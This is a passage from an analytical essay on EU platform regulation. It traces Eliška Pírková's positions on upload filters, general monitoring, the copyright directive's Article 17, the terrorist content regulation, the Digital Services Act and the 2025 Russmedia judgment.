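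Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show that appeals can still provide a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, because each genuine reversal is a removal that the company itself admits was wrong. In their hypothetical case, a platform makes 1 million removals and reverses 47,000, so at least 4.7 per cent were wrong. If users had appealed 100,000 of the removals, the reversal rate would be 47 per cent. But the true error rate could be anywhere between 4.7 and 94.7 per cent, even if the company was right to reject the other 53,000 appeals, because nobody has rechecked the 900,000 removals that users did not appeal.

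The minimum is most useful if the company has committed to a target. If it had promised that no more than 3 per cent of its removals would be wrong, the 47,000 reversals would prove that it had failed, even if a third of those reversals were mistaken. But the DSA does not require companies to set such a target. "Wrong" here means wrong under the company's own rules, so a successful appeal does not show whether those rules are fair.

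Someone independent of the company would have to check a random sample of removed posts, including those nobody appealed, to find the actual error rate. Checking a sample of posts left online would show how much abuse the platform had missed. Testing the claim about unequal errors would require separate results for each language. The DSA already requires very large platforms to report accuracy for each of the 24 official EU languages, which do not include Arabic. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 in the second half of 2025.

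## Her demands and three EU laws

Pírková and Pallero ask lawmakers not to require platforms to carry out either general or specific monitoring. They take their definition of specific monitoring from *L'Oréal v eBay*, a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Under that definition, a platform looks for infringements of the same kind, by the same user and against the same right, for a limited period. They think general and specific monitoring are nearly impossible to separate in practice, because a filter has to check every upload to find even one video.

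That is technically correct. The usual reply is that what the software looks for matters more than how many files it checks. A filter that looks for one listed video detects only whether an upload matches that video. Nobody reads the posts, and the software can discard every fingerprint that doesn't match. A duty to find anything illegal is much more intrusive, because the platform would have to interpret every post.

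The Court of Justice draws roughly the same line. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), it ruled out an order requiring a social network to filter all its users' files, indefinitely and at its own expense, for any work in a music society's repertoire. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), it allowed national courts to order a platform to remove further copies of a post they had found illegal. Such an order may also cover posts with an equivalent message, if the platform can find them with automated tools and need not make its own legal assessment. So the Court accepts that a search of every user's posts can still be specific, which Pírková and Pallero deny.

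The Court's position is reasonable for a single listed file, but it gets weaker as the list grows. Once a platform has built a scanner for one video, adding another 100,000 files takes little extra work, and users cannot see what is on the list. Their protection then depends on who controls the list. A ban on both kinds of monitoring would avoid this problem, but it would also prevent a court from ordering a platform to block new copies of an intimate video, so the person in the video would have to find and report each copy.

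### The copyright directive

Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes a large sharing platform liable when its users upload works without permission. Under Article 17(4), the platform can avoid liability if it has made its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out specific works that rightholders have told it about. When a rightholder reports an infringing copy, the platform must also remove it quickly and try to stop it from returning.

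Other paragraphs protect users. Under Article 17(7), these efforts must not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody. Article 17(8) rules out a general monitoring obligation. Article 17(9) gives users a complaint procedure in which a person reviews the decision, and access to an out-of-court body and the courts.

These rules conflict when, for example, a student uploads a film review with a 20-second clip from the film. The platform needs a filter that recognises the film to keep pirated copies out, but the filter will also recognise the film in the review, which Article 17(7) requires the platform to let through.

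Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the rules. According to Cabrera Blázquez's summary of the case, Poland objected that platforms would have to monitor uploads in advance, generally by filtering them. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2021), Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe advised the judges that EU law may impose some filtering duties if it contains enough safeguards, and that Article 17 had enough.

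The Court agreed in April 2022. It accepted that the largest platforms had no practical alternative to automatic recognition tools and that this restricted freedom of expression, but it found the restriction justified. IPWatchdog's *CJEU Upholds 2019 EU Copyright Directive* (2022) lists among the Court's reasons the ban on general monitoring and the ban on filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content.

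*The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2024) by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for wider access to culture, concludes that platforms must actually avoid blocking lawful uploads, not just make their best efforts to, and may block automatically only if no independent assessment is necessary. A platform may therefore let software block a complete copy of the film but not the review, because somebody would have to judge whether the clip is legitimate criticism.

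No filter can make that judgment reliably, so a legislature that wants to follow the ruling needs an approximate test. Germany's 2021 law presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of a work and combines that part with other material. The extract must also be very short, for instance 15 seconds of film, or the uploader must declare that the law permits the use. The student's 20-second clip would need the declaration. Italy, Spain and Lithuania instead required disputed uploads to stay offline during the complaint procedure, and according to COMMUNIA they had still not changed this by May 2024.

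Pírková has said little about Article 17. She and Simon mention the directive as one of several EU measures against illegal content. In Schmon and Pírková's December 2020 talk, she left the subject to Schmon, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who argued that mandatory automated removal always conflicts with fundamental rights. According to EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU*, digital rights groups in general claim that Article 17 set a precedent for getting round the ban on general monitoring.

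Her clearest position on copyright is in her guide with Pallero, where they prefer a procedure called notice-and-notice. A rightholder sends a complaint to the platform, the platform forwards it to the uploader, and the platform's involvement ends there. The uploader then removes the work or replies within a set time. Courts can still order removal. This would suit the student well, since she could explain why she used the clip. But if hundreds of anonymous accounts had uploaded a small film company's new film, the company might have to go to court over each copy.

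The EU rejected notice-and-notice for these platforms, along with the principle that no law should push platforms to filter uploads. It partly met Pírková and Pallero's demands for human review and appeal. The Court's judgment also made legally binding a limit they had stressed, that software should not decide cases that depend on context. But the Court did not conclude, as they did, that the law must never require filtering.

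### The terrorist content regulation

The European Commission proposed the terrorist content regulation in September 2018. In their March 2020 article, Pírková and Simon object to its reliance on proactive detection, which would make private companies decide what speech is lawful. They also object to letting one country order removals across the EU, since member states do not agree on which groups are terrorist. They add that the public could not check the industry's shared hash database. The article mentions only "precise time frames", but in their guide from the same month, Pírková and Pallero attack the proposed one-hour deadline. They find no research to support it and say an uploader would have no real chance to appeal in time.

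Supporters of proactive tools could point to the Christchurch attack. On the first day, people tried to upload the attacker's video more than 1,000 times a minute, and a platform that waited for reports would have let many people see each copy before removing it. Pírková and Simon concede that such attacks make automated measures necessary. They therefore disagree with the supporters mainly about whether the law should require these tools and who should check their mistakes.

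In October 2020, Access Now's *Terrorist Content Regulation*, written jointly with EDRi, set out seven demands for the final negotiations. The page is listed among Pírková's posts but gives the position of both organisations. The draft at the time allowed 12 hours for removal, which they still considered too short. The final regulation, adopted in April 2021, restored the one-hour limit.

| Demand by Access Now and EDRi | Final regulation | Result |
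|---|---|---|
| A narrow definition of terrorist content | Follows the EU's 2017 directive on terrorist offences, but includes glorification | Partly met |
| No EU-wide orders without safeguards | Orders still apply across the EU; the authority in the platform's home country can review and stop them | Partly met |
| No mandatory automated tools | Authorities cannot require them | Met |
| No referrals (requests to check a post against the platform's own rules) | No binding rules on referrals, but authorities may keep sending them | Partly met |
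| No very short deadlines | One hour | Rejected |
| Independent judicial control of removal orders | Each country chooses the authority, which need not be a court; platforms and users can sue afterwards | Rejected |
| Protection for journalism beyond traditional publishers | Exempts journalistic, educational, artistic and research material, whoever publishes it | Met |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2021) credits civil society groups and sympathetic members of the European Parliament with the exceptions and the narrower definition. It does not single out Pírková.

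Two articles together determine the result on automated tools. Article 3 contains the one-hour order. Article 5 lets an authority require a platform that it considers exposed to terrorist content to take "specific measures". The platform chooses the measures, which could be more moderators, an easier way for users to report posts, or software. If it chooses software, it must provide safeguards such as human oversight. The authority may reject the measures as insufficient, but under Article 5(8) it cannot impose a general monitoring obligation or require the platform to use automated tools.

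This is a real concession, since the Commission's original proposal would have let authorities impose such tools. But a small company with no night staff may still decide a filter is the cheapest way to avoid one-hour orders. The Fundamental Rights Agency also warns that Article 5 may push companies towards intrusive tools.

Access Now did not think the changes were enough. In March 2021 it joined 60 other organisations in asking Parliament to reject the regulation. In Access Now's statement, Pírková said the regulation would endanger fundamental rights, artistic freedom and journalism "while missing its mark". She had also criticised its legal basis in the talk with Schmon. The EU adopted it under its single-market powers, but she thought a law against serious crime belonged under police and judicial cooperation. She attributed the choice to lawmakers seeing platforms as the fastest and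 most effective enforcers, and said the rule of law required public authorities to decide.

In November 2023, Access Now and five other organisations, led by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the decree that applied the regulation in France. A national court cannot annul an EU regulation, so they wanted the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to refer the question to the Court of Justice. In Access Now's *Let the courts decide* (2023), Pírková said that fighting terrorism did not justify endangering the free expression of millions of people. The page also warns that authorities can force platforms to take specific measures, which may include upload filters. It does not mention that authorities cannot insist on a filter, though platforms may choose to use one.

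The Conseil d'État dismissed the case on 16 June 2025. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that the specific measures were precise, targeted and proportionate and imposed no general monitoring obligation, and that the available remedies were adequate. EDRi complains in *French Administrative Supreme Court illegitimately buries the debate over internet censorship law* (2025) that the court also refused to refer the case to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice therefore did not rule in this case on whether the regulation respects fundamental rights, but a court in another country could still ask it to.

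### The Digital Services Act

Pírková was much more positive about the DSA. When the Commission published its draft in December 2020, she called it a good start. She welcomed a clause stating that platforms do not lose their liability protection merely because they voluntarily search for illegal content. She and Pallero had criticised the e-Commerce Directive for lacking such a clause. Her main procedural complaint was that platforms would not have to notify users before acting on their posts, and that users could not send a counter-notice. She also wanted different procedures for different kinds of content.

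During the negotiations she often warned that the law could get worse. In Access Now's *Civil society to EU* (September 2021), she said a wrong decision could "steamroll freedom of expression" and harm historically oppressed communities. A month later, in Access Now's *Digital Services Act* (2021), she predicted that a bad law would be copied around the world. That December, in Access Now's *Victories In The DSA Vote*, she praised a parliamentary committee for resisting corporate interests.

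Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member who took part in the talks, said Parliament's negotiating position ruled out new filtering duties. The deal that the governments and Parliament reached in April 2022 left out that protection. Access Now's *EU's Political Deal On The Digital Services Act* (2022) calls the loss of a safeguard against legally required automated decisions a missed opportunity. Pírková said at the time that the law put people first but could have been more ambitious.

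The final DSA keeps the ban on general monitoring, so it meets the most basic of her demands. It does not ban specific monitoring, and national courts can still order platforms to look for particular items. It also does not prevent a later EU law from requiring filters.

The DSA is closer to Pírková and Pallero's guide on who decides legality than her disappointment with the draft suggests. They wanted a private complaint to create liability only for manifestly illegal content. Under the DSA, a complaint gives a platform knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The two tests are similar, but Pírková and Pallero also wanted legislators to list the types of content, which the DSA doesn't do. In a harder case, such as a disputed accusation of corruption, a platform that keeps the post up after a complaint has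 a good argument that it did not know the post was illegal. But it can't be sure a court will agree, so it still has a reason to delete the post.

A platform must give the user reasons for a removal, including the rule it applied and whether it used automated means. It must give them by the time the restriction takes effect, whereas Pírková and Pallero had asked for them beforehand. The user then has at least six months to complain. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means, but software may still make the first decision alone. If a filter removes a video about a demonstration and a human reviewer restores it the following week, the organisers have still lost their audience.

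Online platforms must also send their reasons to a public database run by the Commission. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes this as a form of "automated transparency" and traces how platforms upload the explanations automatically. The DSA also requires reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, which partly meets Pírková and Pallero's demand for transparency. They also wanted independent assessment of the tools, and the largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit. But the law sets no common method for calculating accuracy, which is one reason the published figures are hard to compare.

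The European Commission told the European Parliament that explanations and appeals under the DSA had led platforms to restore millions of posts. This is good evidence that complaining can work, but it also means that platforms had wrongly restricted millions of posts, at least by their own later judgment.

Enforcement has so far done less for users who lose lawful posts. In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta rejected the accusation. If the finding is right, the defect is serious, because a user's explanation may be a reviewer's only way to learn the context the software lacked. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data, not for wrongful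 removals.

In August 2024, Access Now joined ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in asking Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, to stop politicising the law's enforcement, according to Access Now's *Eliška Pírková* page.

### Checks before publication after Russmedia

On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice gave a judgment that makes the ban on general monitoring look less secure. The case, *Russmedia* (C-492/23), began in 2018, when somebody posted an advert on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

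The Court held that Russmedia was responsible for the personal data in the advert under the EU's data protection law (GDPR) because it published adverts for its own commercial purposes. Such a site must identify adverts containing sensitive data before it publishes them and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If not, it must refuse the advert unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. The Court said that the e-Commerce Directive's protection for hosts does not exempt the site from these duties, and that the duties do not amount to general monitoring.

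That denial is hard to accept by Pírková and Pallero's reasoning, because the site has to examine every advert to find those with sensitive data. The task is also harder than hash matching, because software may recognise an advert for sexual services but can't tell from the text and photographs whether the woman placed it. An identity check can establish this, but it makes anonymous advertising harder. The case is still difficult for anybody who wants platforms to act only after a complaint, because the woman's photographs continued to circulate even though Russmedia acted faster than almost any notice procedure would require.

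The judgment therefore brings back mandatory checks before publication, at least for sensitive data in classified adverts. It is unclear whether the judgment also applies to social networks. Sensitive data include information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life, so a network under the same duty might have to check a post about a neighbour's illness before anyone could read it. The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let the company copy, change and pass on adverts, and many social networks have similar terms. A court could still treat social networks differently because their users mostly post conversation rather than adverts. The DSA's ban on general monitoring may not settle the question, since the DSA does not change the GDPR's rules.
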